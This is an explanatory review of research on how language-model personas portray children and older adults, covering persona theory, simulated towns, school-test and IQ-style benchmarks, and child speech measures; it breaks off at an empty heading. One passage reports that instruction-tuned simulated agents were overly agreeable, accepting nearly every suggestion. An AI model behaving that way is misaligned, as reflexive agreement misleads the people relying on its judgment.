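# Age fidelity in language-model personas: how well models portray children and older adults

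## What an age persona is, and the report that children and older people come out as adults

A persona is a description of a person that a large language model is asked to play, and an age persona is one that states an age or a school grade. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can do so in almost any voice. A market researcher might have it answer a survey as "a retired bus driver of 78". A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for children might have the model chat with it as "a 7-year-old girl". Teachers, care trainers and social scientists use personas in similar ways.

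All of these uses assume some age fidelity, meaning that the persona behaves roughly like real people of that age. The simplest method is age prompting, which means stating the age in the prompt without changing the model. In 2025 a group of business and computer science researchers reported that their child persona acted like an adult and their elderly personas were hard to tell from middle-aged ones. They suspected that the cause was the training text, which they thought came mostly from adults.

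### How a model comes to play a person

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Predicting people's words requires some understanding of those people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to account for what each of them knows and wants. A model trained on enough such text can simulate many characters.

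In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the answers they prefer, such as helpful and accurate ones. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic think of the Assistant as another character in the model's repertoire, but a heavily trained one. They consider this a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is.

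A persona prompt instructs the model to play a character other than the Assistant. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the model keeps all its knowledge. Marks and colleagues discuss characters who come out wrong because the model lacks the ability to portray them, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a character who gets it wrong too. A child is hard to portray for the opposite reason, because the model has to hold back knowledge it has.

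Isaac Kauvar traced one such case inside a model for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Kauvar told Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, that it was a preschool student, and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and that this sounded like "a big math problem for grown-ups". It gave the right answer, 3√3, when told it was a graduate student or given no persona. Kauvar then examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts. The phrase "preschool student" activated a feature for children of preschool age, although the prompt didn't mention an age or use a word for child. That feature in turn activated features for a child speaking and for the Assistant playing a role, which strengthened the path to "I don't know". When Kauvar tripled the strength of one feature without giving the model a persona, it answered a question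 about its age with "I'm 5 years old!"

So the model has something like a concept of a small child, and that concept changes its answers. But a second feature, for hard problems, also feeds the "I don't know" path. The square root of 25 does not activate that feature, and the preschooler persona answers it. A real preschooler knows neither root. The persona's difficulty threshold seems to be based on what is hard for someone who already knows square roots. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It illustrates a mechanism, but it comes from one prompt and one model, so it does not show how often the mechanism fails.

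A persona that has little effect presumably leaves a model close to its default Assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, recorded the internal activity for each, and looked for the main way in which the roles differed. In all three models, this dimension ran from figures such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The default Assistant sat almost at the far end, beside the consultants. When the researchers pushed two base models (models that have had only pretraining) toward that end, the models increasingly wrote as people with supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to be built on a type of character that models already learn in pretraining.

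These are all jobs that adults hold, so it is reasonable to expect an adult default, in which models fall back to the behaviour of a young or middle-aged adult. This is an inference from job titles, since Lu and colleagues did not measure age. Their list of roles did include a teenager, which was next to the procrastinator and the amateur in two of the models.

### From a persona to an agent in a town

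A prompt is enough for a persona that answers one question, but simulating a week of a persona's life takes a more complex program. The usual design comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began as a paragraph of description, and the program then ran in a loop.

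It starts with memory. Whatever an agent perceives goes into a running list in plain English, the memory stream, which soon grows too long to fit in a prompt. Before each decision the program therefore scores every memory and hands the model only the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program first rescales each term to between 0 and 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last used the memory, so about 43% of it is left after a week without use. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 (cleaning the room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, when enough important things have happened, the program also has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student is devoted to his research, and stores those too.

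Next, the model generates a plan for the day in five to eight chunks, then splits them into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues found that without a plan, an agent would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, and the model's output determines whether the agent continues with the plan or reacts, and what it says if someone is there to talk to.

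Age appears in this loop as a few words in the character's description. The same model rates memories and writes plans and dialogue for every character, and every character's memories fade at the same rate.

Park and colleagues tested how believable their agents were by having a hundred adults in the United States watch replays of an agent's life and rank several sets of interview answers. The full design rated highest (29.89), ahead of crowdworkers who had written answers in character (22.95) and the same agents with no access to memories, plans or reflections (21.21). This is a good result for a game or a rehearsal tool but weak evidence of fidelity, because nobody compared the agents with the kind of people they represented, and an adult judge may well find an adult's idea of a child believable. Park and colleagues warned that agents might be unconvincing for some groups, particularly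 marginalised ones, because data about them are limited. They also noticed that training to follow instructions seemed to make the agents polite and agreeable. One agent who was planning a Valentine's party hardly ever turned down a suggestion, including one for a professional networking event.

### The 2025 report

In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior*, Chu, Terhorst and colleagues (2025) adopted this design so that a business could test a price discount on simulated customers before trying it on real ones. Their town had 11 agents and 10 locations, and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 generated the agents' plans and conversations. The agents had jobs, homes, incomes and friends, and one had a spouse in town.

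Three needs drove the agents. Groceries ran down with each meal, and an agent went shopping when its stock was low. Energy fell with work, travel and time, and food or rest restored it. Money came from wages or business income and limited what an agent could buy. An agent whose energy dropped below 20 got an emergency prompt about finding food, and one whose energy reached zero could not act until the program moved it home. The prompt gave the model the agent's needs, memories and location, along with the available places. The model returned an action with a reason, for example that the agent had skipped breakfast and was near the chicken shop.

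Midway through the simulated week, the Fried Chicken Shop cut its prices by 20%, and its revenue rose from $100.60 on the second day to $152.11 on the third. Its share of the town's spending rose from 30% on the first day to 41% on the third, while the Local Diner's fell from 62% to 48%. Total spending did not grow steadily, so customers had mostly switched sellers. Chu and colleagues note that real discounts also tend to shift purchases between sellers, and they take this agreement as support for the simulation. They did not compare the simulated results with the sales of any actual shop.

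In a short passage on known limitations near the end of the paper, Chu and colleagues write that they "observed fidelity gaps when modeling children and older adults". A 7-year-old agent with childlike attributes still behaved like an adult, for instance by requesting coffee when tired, and it lacked a child's curiosity and emotional tone. Elderly agents differed little from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned health concerns, unfamiliar technology or traditional views. The researchers thought the likely cause was that internet users aged roughly 18 to 45 dominate the training data. They worried about the effect on simulations of children's products, of design for elderly consumers, and of families and care. They suggested persona-specific adapters (small sets of added weights) and age-targeted fine-tuning (further training aimed at an age group) as possible remedies, but tested neither.

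This evidence is very thin. The 11 agents in the reported experiment were between 22 and 35 years old, so none were children, middle-aged or elderly. The observations presumably come from other runs, which the paper does not describe. The passage gives no details of how often the child asked for coffee, how many elderly agents there were, or who judged that they seemed middle-aged. It also includes no measure, no comparison with real people of any age, and no source for the 18-to-45 figure. The evidence comes from one model, which DeepSeek has since replaced. The town also had a coffee shop and an energy meter, which may partly explain why the child asked for coffee.

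Another weakness of the complaint about older agents is its assumption that real older people often bring up their health, their trouble with technology and their traditional views. They may do so in some settings, but Chu and colleagues offer no evidence of it. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether a 75-year-old agent who goes out for lunch and talks about the mayor is a failure of simulation or a realistic portrayal.

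The report may still be right. People who build a system can notice things before anyone measures them, and an adult default would fit what Lu and colleagues found inside other models. But Chu and colleagues offer only an anecdote and a hypothesis, and testing that hypothesis requires more specific questions than whether an agent seems its age.

### Four things that "acting one's age" can mean

The coffee complaint in the report is about a mismatch between one persona and its age, while the complaint about the elderly agents is about a missing difference between two ages. A persona can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so it helps to define them separately. The age norm for a test is the known average and spread of scores among real people of a given age.

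**Level** compares the persona's average score with the norm for its age. A 7-year-old persona that instantly works out 15% off $23.99 has too high a level, even if it talks like a child. What a persona says about itself is a poor guide to its level, as an experiment with adult personas shows. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) wrote personas whose tendency to stop and reflect ranged from low to high, and gave them trick questions. One question was how much dirt there is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. Many people calculate 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. In four runs with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got every trick question right, including those described as unreflective. Fewer than 10% of the 473 real adults in the study did. Yet when the same personas filled in questionnaires about their personality and how much they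 like hard thinking, their answers closely followed their descriptions. If this carries over to age, a child persona could say that it finds maths hard and still solve problems that are too difficult for most children its age.

**Order** is whether personas of different ages rank the way real people of those ages do. If siblings aged 7, 13 and 16 each tried to follow the instructions for a flat-pack bookcase, we would expect the oldest to get furthest. A model could make all three too competent and still rank them correctly, which would be enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a tutoring program adjusts to older pupils. It could also get the order wrong. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 with age prompting alone scored 0.53 at age 7, 0.46 at 13 and 0.52 at 16. Where real scores fall in old age, the personas'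 scores should fall too.

**Variation** is how much people of the same age differ. In a class of 7-year-olds, one child may be reading chapter books while another still sounds out short words. Twenty-five personas that all read like the average pupil would have the right level but misrepresent the class, an error called flattening. The natural measure of flattening is the spread of the personas' scores divided by the spread of real people's scores, which should be near 1. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, computed this ratio for four public datasets that pair human answers with model predictions of them. The typical values were 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of the datasets, and 0.99 in the fourth, a survey on an American election. These figures are not specific to age, but they suggest that checking only averages will often miss flattening. Of the 52 empirical papers that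 Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only averages.

The ratio can also mislead. In the three runs that Weatherhead and colleagues made with other models, scores varied more than people's did, because many personas got full marks and most of the rest got almost everything wrong. Real adults mostly scored in between. A simulated class of very high and very low scorers could match a real class's spread without resembling it, so the shape of the distribution matters too.

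**Consistency** means only that a persona stays the same. A grandmother who has never owned a smartphone should not be recommending apps by the end of the conversation, or become an enthusiast when the researcher runs it again. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this across seven models, using adult personas with weak, moderate or strong signs of attention deficit disorder. Over 3,473 separate conversations, the personas' self-ratings were very stable, and the persona description accounted for about 92% of the variance. Self-ratings also held steady within long conversations, but the behaviour faded. Outside ratings of the personas with strong signs dropped by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between the 6th and 18th turns.

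Researchers can measure both consistency and variation by running prompts many times, so the two are easy to confuse. Fifty runs of one 7-year-old persona show how steady that persona is, but they are not a sample of fifty children. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues call stability a prerequisite for simulating people, which seems right, but it is not sufficient. Measuring stability requires no comparison with real people, so a 7-year-old persona that asked for coffee every afternoon would still count as fully stable.

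## Child personas: do they know and reason like children?

Child personas are a good test of age fidelity because schools and psychologists have long measured what children can do at each age. For example, testing agencies know what share of 10-year-olds can answer a given reading question, and a researcher can put the same question to a 10-year-old persona. The earliest studies made age prompting look promising, mostly because they tested whether older personas did better than younger ones. Later studies measured how well each persona did for its age, and the results were much less encouraging.

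### Early studies: older personas did better

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, on a gambling game with two slot machines, each with a hidden average payout. The researchers listed in the prompt what each machine had paid so far and asked which one the model would choose "if you were a 4 year old". Each game lasted ten choices. The main personas were 2, 4, 7, 13 and 20 years old, and each played 2,000 games with each of six wordings of the prompt.

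A good player has to divide those ten choices between exploiting the machine that has paid better and exploring the one they know less about. Salewski and colleagues estimated how much each persona did of both:

P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

V is how much more machine 1 seems to pay than machine 2, judging by the payouts so far. U is how much more uncertain the estimate for machine 1 is than the estimate for machine 2. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A persona with a large β₁ tends to choose the machine that seems to pay more, while one with a large β₂ tends to choose the machine it is less certain about.

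Psychologists have found that children do more directed exploration than adults, and the personas showed the same trend. Between ages 2 and 20, β₂ fell with age (regression coefficient −0.03), β₁ rose (0.04), and older personas won more. From 20 to 60, age had no significant effect on winnings.

In another experiment, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car as each persona, without naming them, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to sort photographs. The program got about 4% right with the 2-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with the 20-year-old's. So ChatGPT could leave out details its persona wouldn't know.

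Salewski and colleagues didn't have children play the slot machines or describe the cars. They compared their personas with a general trend in the literature, and that comparison can only show whether the ages fall in the right order. The youngest personas can hardly be performing at the right level, since a real 2-year-old can't read a list of payouts such as −3.5 and −2.7, let alone act on it.

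Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, tested the understanding of false beliefs, a skill that children develop on a better-known timetable. In a classic story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is still there. Three-year-olds often get this wrong, but most children get it right by four and a half. In a second task, the child is asked what a twin sister would expect to find in a candy box that has pencils inside.

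GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 played children aged 1 to 6 in 1,296 conversations. The parent's lines were fixed and the model wrote the child's. The researchers conveyed the child's age in three ways. Some prompts stated it. Others first had the model explain, as an expert, what children understand about other minds at different ages. The rest didn't mention the age, but opened with about 100 turns of a recorded conversation with a child of that age.

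The personas generally answered correctly more often as they got older, and Milička and colleagues concluded that models can play down their abilities to suit a persona. But on the Maxi story, GPT-4 gave a high proportion of correct answers even when playing a 1-year-old. In *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024), Marklová said that training on human feedback had made even very young personas answer more like adults.

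The scoring may make the youngest personas look a little more advanced than they were. Milička and colleagues calculated accuracy only from replies that named one of the two expected answers, such as the cupboard or the drawer. GPT-4's 1-year-old personas were the most likely to say something else or nothing, as real 1-year-olds would, and the calculation excluded those conversations.

Both tasks are also famous, and the researchers thought it plausible that they appeared in the models' training data. If so, the data probably also included the ages at which children pass them. This information did not always lead to an accurate portrayal. One 2-year-old persona answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note explaining that a child of two may not understand that Maxi has different knowledge, and would expect Maxi to look in the last place the chocolate had been. The note describes the usual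 mistake fairly, but a child who made that mistake would say the drawer, and the persona had given the correct answer.

### Scoring a persona against real pupils

To check whether a persona performs at a child's level, researchers need real children's results on the same questions. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used 489 multiple-choice questions (249 in mathematics and 240 in reading) from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government testing programme that publishes the percentage of pupils who chose each answer. The questions were for grades 4, 8 and 12 (roughly ages 9 to 10, 13 to 14 and 17 to 18). Eleven models answered them, first with no persona and then as an average pupil in the grade.

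Raw percentages would be hard to compare, because one set of questions may be harder than another. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which puts people and questions on the same scale. If a test-taker has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, then

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The difficulty of a question comes from the proportion p of real pupils who got it right:

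b ≈ ln((1 − p) / p)

A question that 40% of pupils answer correctly has a difficulty of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. An average pupil has an ability of 0, so the formula puts their chance of answering correctly at e^(−0.41) / (1 + e^(−0.41)), or 0.40. A test-taker with an ability of 2 has a chance of e^(1.59) / (1 + e^(1.59)), or about 0.83. To score a model, the researchers found the ability that would make its right and wrong answers most likely, then converted that ability to a percentile among pupils. An ability of 0 is the 50th percentile and an ability of 2 is about the 98th.

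An average pupil should therefore come out near 50 in every grade and subject. Here are four of the eleven models, with the percentile before the researchers added the persona and the percentile after:

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
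| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 63.7 → 57.8 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

The persona hardly changed the scores of OpenAI's o3-Mini, one of the strongest models in the study. In grade 12 mathematics, it did slightly better as an average pupil than as itself. The scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, dropped too far. In grade 4 reading, it fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, while random guessing would score at about the 4th. One of the prompts may help to explain such falls. It told the model to decide first whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to give the wrong answer that such a pupil would most likely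 choose. This prompt changed scores more than the others did. A model that underestimates pupils will get nearly everything wrong when it follows these instructions.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's grade 4 and grade 12 pupils were both close to average, but in grade 8 mathematics the same kind of instruction took it to the 12th percentile. Mistral-7B was near the middle in mathematics even without a persona, because it wasn't very good at the subject. Averaged over the eleven models, personas brought scores closer to the 50th percentile, but the remaining gap ranged from 15 points in grade 12 reading to 31 in grade 4 reading. No combination of model and prompt worked across all grades and both subjects. Two models trained for teaching did no better than the general ones.

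Even a score at the 50th percentile would not show that a model reasons like an average child, because a weak model and an average child can get the same number of questions right while missing different ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise warns that a drop in performance is not enough to show that a model is simulating a student faithfully.

The percentiles depend on an assumption about how much pupils differ from one another, because the published data give only totals for each question. Srivatsa and colleagues assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If real pupils vary more, a model at the 98th percentile should be somewhat lower, although the average stays the same. Each grade answered only its own questions, so the study can show that a grade 4 persona reads too well for grade 4, but not whether it reads worse than a grade 8 persona from the same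 model.

### A profile that no child has

A percentile also doesn't show which of a persona's abilities are too advanced for its age. Shen and colleagues' ChildAgentEval benchmark, from May 2026, measures abilities separately with ten subtests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard IQ test. The model takes the subtests in a web browser by clicking and typing. Three cover verbal knowledge, three visual reasoning, two working memory (for example, repeating digits or putting mixed letters and numbers in order) and two processing speed.

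The out-of-order totals that GPT-5.4 got from age prompting alone (0.53 of the available marks at age 7, 0.49 at 10, 0.46 at 13 and 0.52 at 16) are less interesting than its scores for the separate abilities. Shen and colleagues compared these with norms for each age and reported them as z-scores, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the average child. IQ-style scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the conversion is

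score = 100 + 15z

At age 7, GPT-5.4's z-score for working memory was 5.33, which makes a score of 180. For visual reasoning it was −2.00, which makes 70. The same conversion for all four ages gives:

| Age of persona | Verbal knowledge | Working memory | Visual reasoning | Processing speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 | 131 |
| 10 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 | 120 |
| 13 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 | 102 |
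| 16 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 | 103 |

If scores follow a bell curve, about one child in 20 million would reach a memory score of 180. GPT-5.4 reached it by getting full marks on both memory subtests, which it did at every persona age. Its score drops from 180 to 167 for older personas only because real teenagers remember more than real 7-year-olds.

Meanwhile, the same 7-year-old persona did worse at visual reasoning than about 98% of children its age, earning 9% of the marks on a block-pattern task. But the 16-year-old persona earned only 15%, so the low score should not be credited to the younger persona. GPT-5.4 seems to have done poorly on these puzzles whatever age it was playing.

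This persona's results reflect the model's own mix of strengths and weaknesses, which no age group shares. An adult who forgot to act like a 7-year-old would do well on both the memory tasks and the block patterns. "Adult default" is a reasonable name for a child persona that asks for coffee, but it does not describe these results.

At 13 and 16, the GPT-5.4 persona's overall IQ is almost exactly average because its extraordinary memory and very poor visual reasoning cancel out. Someone who checked only the overall column would wrongly conclude that the model plays teenagers very well.

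Other models had different profiles. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 108 for visual reasoning when playing a 7-year-old, close to a real child's score, but 72 when playing a 16-year-old. Its vocabulary marks varied in a way that child development would not explain, from 12% at age 7 to 79% at 10, 75% at 13 and 24% at 16.

The dip from 0.53 to 0.46 in GPT-5.4's totals may be due to chance. Shen and colleagues ran each model once at each of the four ages and report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. They used the setting that always picks the most likely next word, which makes a run easier to reproduce but does not show how much the score would change with a slightly different prompt. A subtest also ends after several failures in a row, so a model that fails several early questions in a row can lose most of the marks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the full marks for memory at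 all four ages.

The norms are also a weak point because they come from children who took the original test in person with an examiner. No children took the web version, which has different questions, so the converted scores are approximate at best. Processing speed scores are the least trustworthy because the measured times include network and model response delays. The verbal scores are more reliable because human raters checked every open-ended answer without knowing the persona's age or which model wrote it. Shen and colleagues added written limits on memory, vocabulary and reasoning, which brought several models' results closer to the expected age order.

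### Right order, wrong level

The early studies and the school tests are compatible, because a persona prompt can push a model's answers in the right direction without pushing them far enough. For example, suppose three children have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. Under the Rasch formula, their chances of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 are 27%, 50% and 73%. If a model plays all three children but adds 3 to each one's ability, the chances become 88%, 95% and 98%.

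The order is still right, but the youngest persona now does better than the oldest real child, and the gap between youngest and oldest has shrunk from 46 points to 10. With only a few questions per persona, noise could easily hide the remaining differences. Personas that are much too capable will therefore tend to look alike, even if the model partly captures how the ages differ.

For some purposes, it does little harm if simulated pupils perform at the wrong level. Test developers who want to know which questions are hard before paying for a trial with real pupils need only rank the questions correctly by difficulty. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole classes answering 631 mathematics questions from the same US assessment. In each class, 25% of the pupils were below basic level, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced, and the prompts described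 what pupils at each level could do. The study then compared the shares of simulated and real pupils who got each question right.

The best correlations were 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12, which is good enough for a first screening of questions. The models did much worse when Acquaye and colleagues asked them directly what percentage of pupils would get a question right. This suggests that the models had not memorised the real percentages, which are on a public website, because memorisation should have made the direct question work at least as well.

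But a correlation doesn't measure whether simulated pupils score as high as real ones. If real pupils get 30%, 50% and 70% on three questions and simulated pupils get 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Acquaye and colleagues chose correlation because they wanted to estimate the relative difficulty of the questions. Their results provide little evidence about whether a simulated fourth-grader is as good at mathematics as a real one.

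They also found that models that were worse at mathematics tended to predict better, and singled out Google's Gemma family. Weak mathematics can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-27B solved about the same share of the questions (81% and 83%), but their correlations in grade 8 were 0.44 and 0.72.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are old by now, but better models don't seem to portray children's reading more accurately. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had data on how 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 750 questions about short texts. They asked six models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old in grade 5, and told them that the student "may not always answer correctly".

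Real pupils got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini got 95.8%, slightly closer to the children than the newer models. Prompts written entirely in Norwegian gave similar results. When Balog and Bakken asked two of the models to play a below-average pupil instead, one still scored near the top.

The simulated pupils' scores also varied too little, clustering just below full marks, while real pupils ranged from very weak to excellent. Random guessing matched the real distribution better than any of the six models did. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, guessing scored 0.518 and the models scored 0.634 to 0.773. Some of the narrowness was inevitable because all 1,198 simulated pupils were runs of the same fifth-grader. The error in the average is more telling, because even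 a single typical pupil should get the average right.

The personas also had difficulty with different questions than the real pupils did. When Balog and Bakken split the real pupils into two halves, question difficulty for one half correlated at 0.895 with difficulty for the other. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and the real pupils was 0.255. Random guessing had a higher correlation with the pupils, 0.409, presumably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and children. GPT-5.4's correlation is also far below what Acquaye and colleagues got from their mixed classes. One likely reason is that a model that gets 97% of questions right makes too few mistakes to show which ones are difficult.

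Some of the gap may be due to effort. The pupils took an anonymous test and could choose between texts, but a bored 10-year-old may still click an answer without trying, and Balog and Bakken acknowledge that motivation and tiredness affect scores. If so, 68.7% underestimates how well the children can read. The personas' answers would still be inaccurate, because their task was to answer as a typical pupil would, including any effects of boredom.

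Newer models also tend to misjudge difficulty without a persona. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were especially likely to underestimate the difficulty of hard reading and writing questions, and having the models answer as a weak student helped only slightly.

Written tests cover only part of what people want from a simulated child. Trainee teachers practise in conversation with simulated pupils, who have to keep making the same mistake while the teacher tries to correct it. A common subtraction mistake is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that 52 − 38 comes out as 26. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5. Each persona went well beyond age, with a profile of what the child knew, how the child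 reasoned and which misconceptions to keep.

Xu and colleagues classified the errors in which a simulated pupil broke its profile. The pupil showed knowledge or methods it should not have had in 66.9% of errors in grade 3 subtraction, 55.4% in grade 5 science and 36.5% in grade 1 addition. In another 8% to 12% of errors, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned from the teacher when its profile ruled this out. The researchers call both kinds of error competence leakage. In grade 1 addition, most errors were of other kinds. These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils go wrong, because the researchers chose conversations that contained at least one error.

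For cases of leakage from the two later grades, they then gave several models the teacher's last remark again, either alone or with the preceding conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had made the original errors, failed again on 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the remark and on 90.0% when its instructions included the conversation. In the science scenario, the rates were 21.6% and 47.1%. A persona that passes a written test may therefore still break character in a lesson. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has to reconcile keeping the misconception with responding to a teacher who is trying to correct it.

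Real pupils with a teacher like that sometimes learn. A profile that forbids learning is convenient for training because every trainee meets the same difficulty, but a real child who never learned anything would be unusual. Some behavior counted as an error in this study might look natural in a classroom.

More capable models generally leaked less in Xu and colleagues' tests, which went up to GPT-5.5, whereas Balog and Bakken's more capable models did slightly worse. The prompts may explain the difference. "Act like a typical 10-year-old" leaves the model to work out what such a child would get wrong, while a profile states this explicitly, and stronger models are usually better at following detailed instructions. When GPT-5.5 reasoned at length, it did slightly better on single questions but was more likely to break the profile in conversations than when it answered straight away.

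## Child personas: speech, feelings and use in safety tests

School tests and practice lessons measure what a simulated child knows, but the complaint about the 7-year-old in the simulated town was partly that it lacked a child's curiosity and emotional tone. These qualities matter most when developers test whether a chatbot is safe for children by having another model play a child and talk to it. If the simulated child talks and reacts like an adult, the developers mostly learn how the chatbot treats adults.

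### Speech compared with real transcripts

Researchers who study how children learn to talk share transcripts in a public archive called CHILDES. Liu and Fourtassi (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, took 40 of its conversations between children and caregivers, ten for each age from 2 to 5. That gave them about 6,600 pairs of an utterance and a reply. They mainly wanted to know whether a model can talk like a caregiver, but a long test conversation also needs a child. So they had GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B play both parts, and compared each part with the transcripts on six measures:

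| Measure | What it captures | Real children from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | How concrete people rate the words ("spoon" against "idea") | Falls |
| Word density | Share of words that carry content rather than grammar | Falls |
| Length | Words per sentence | Rises |
| Complexity | How many layers of grammar a sentence has | Rises |
| Alignment | Similarity in meaning to what the other speaker says | Falls |
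| Diversity | Difference in meaning among the speaker's own utterances | Rises |

For the last two, a program turns each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for utterances with similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. Then

diversity = average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of a speaker's utterances

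A child who only ever said "more juice" would score 0.

When the models wrote one reply at a time, they followed all six age trends, even without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's values were often fairly close to the real children's, and closer than Llama 3's on most measures.

In longer conversations, the simulated children used considerably longer and more complex sentences and echoed their partner more. Longer sentences are typical of an older child, but real children echo less as they grow, so the extra echoing is a shift towards a younger age.

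Liu and Fourtassi then put the first three exchanges of the real conversation into the prompt. This brought Llama 3's single replies closer to the transcripts on several measures. In long conversations, it shortened the simulated children's sentences but only slightly reduced their complexity and echoing. Adding an explicit length limit to the prompt did not shorten them further. An older, smaller chatbot trained on CHILDES transcripts wrote reasonable single replies but became erratic and repetitive in conversation.

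The simulated child's conversation partner may have caused some of the drift. The partner was also a model, and its sentences moved away from those of real caregivers. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3 made no noticeable difference, but both speakers were still models. The simulated child might have stayed closer to its age with a real parent.

The six measures also cover only some aspects of speech. They don't directly count dropped words, mispronunciations or invented grammar, and they don't assess whether a child would say a given sentence at all. For example, few 4-year-olds say "I respect your decision", even though it is only four words long.

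The earlier *HumBEL* (Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani, 2023) tried to estimate a model's own language age, without assigning it a persona. A speech-language pathologist gave two versions of GPT-3.5 parts of a clinical language exam for people aged 5 to 21. The exam's age norms allow the clinician to convert a score into a language age.

The older version repeated sentences as well as someone over 21. It scored at the level of a child between 3 and almost 6, depending on the wording of the prompt, at picking the two words in a small group that belong together. Its score for the social use of language was that of a child under 3. The newer version reached the level of a 14-year-old on the word task but was still under 3 on social use, partly because it could not use gestures and did not start conversations.

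Even the age estimate for a single skill was unreliable. The word task normally ends after four wrong answers in a row, because the questions get progressively harder for children. But the older model missed easy pairs such as shirt and jacket and got hard ones such as copious and teem right. With one of the prompts, ignoring the stopping rule raised its score from 3% to 50% and its language age from 3 years 2 months to 7 years 5 months.

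Sicilia and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an intellectual age. The models are long out of date, but their uneven profile resembles the results of later intelligence tests on child personas. To talk like a 7-year-old, a model with this profile would have to suppress some skills heavily and others hardly at all.

### Feelings and motives

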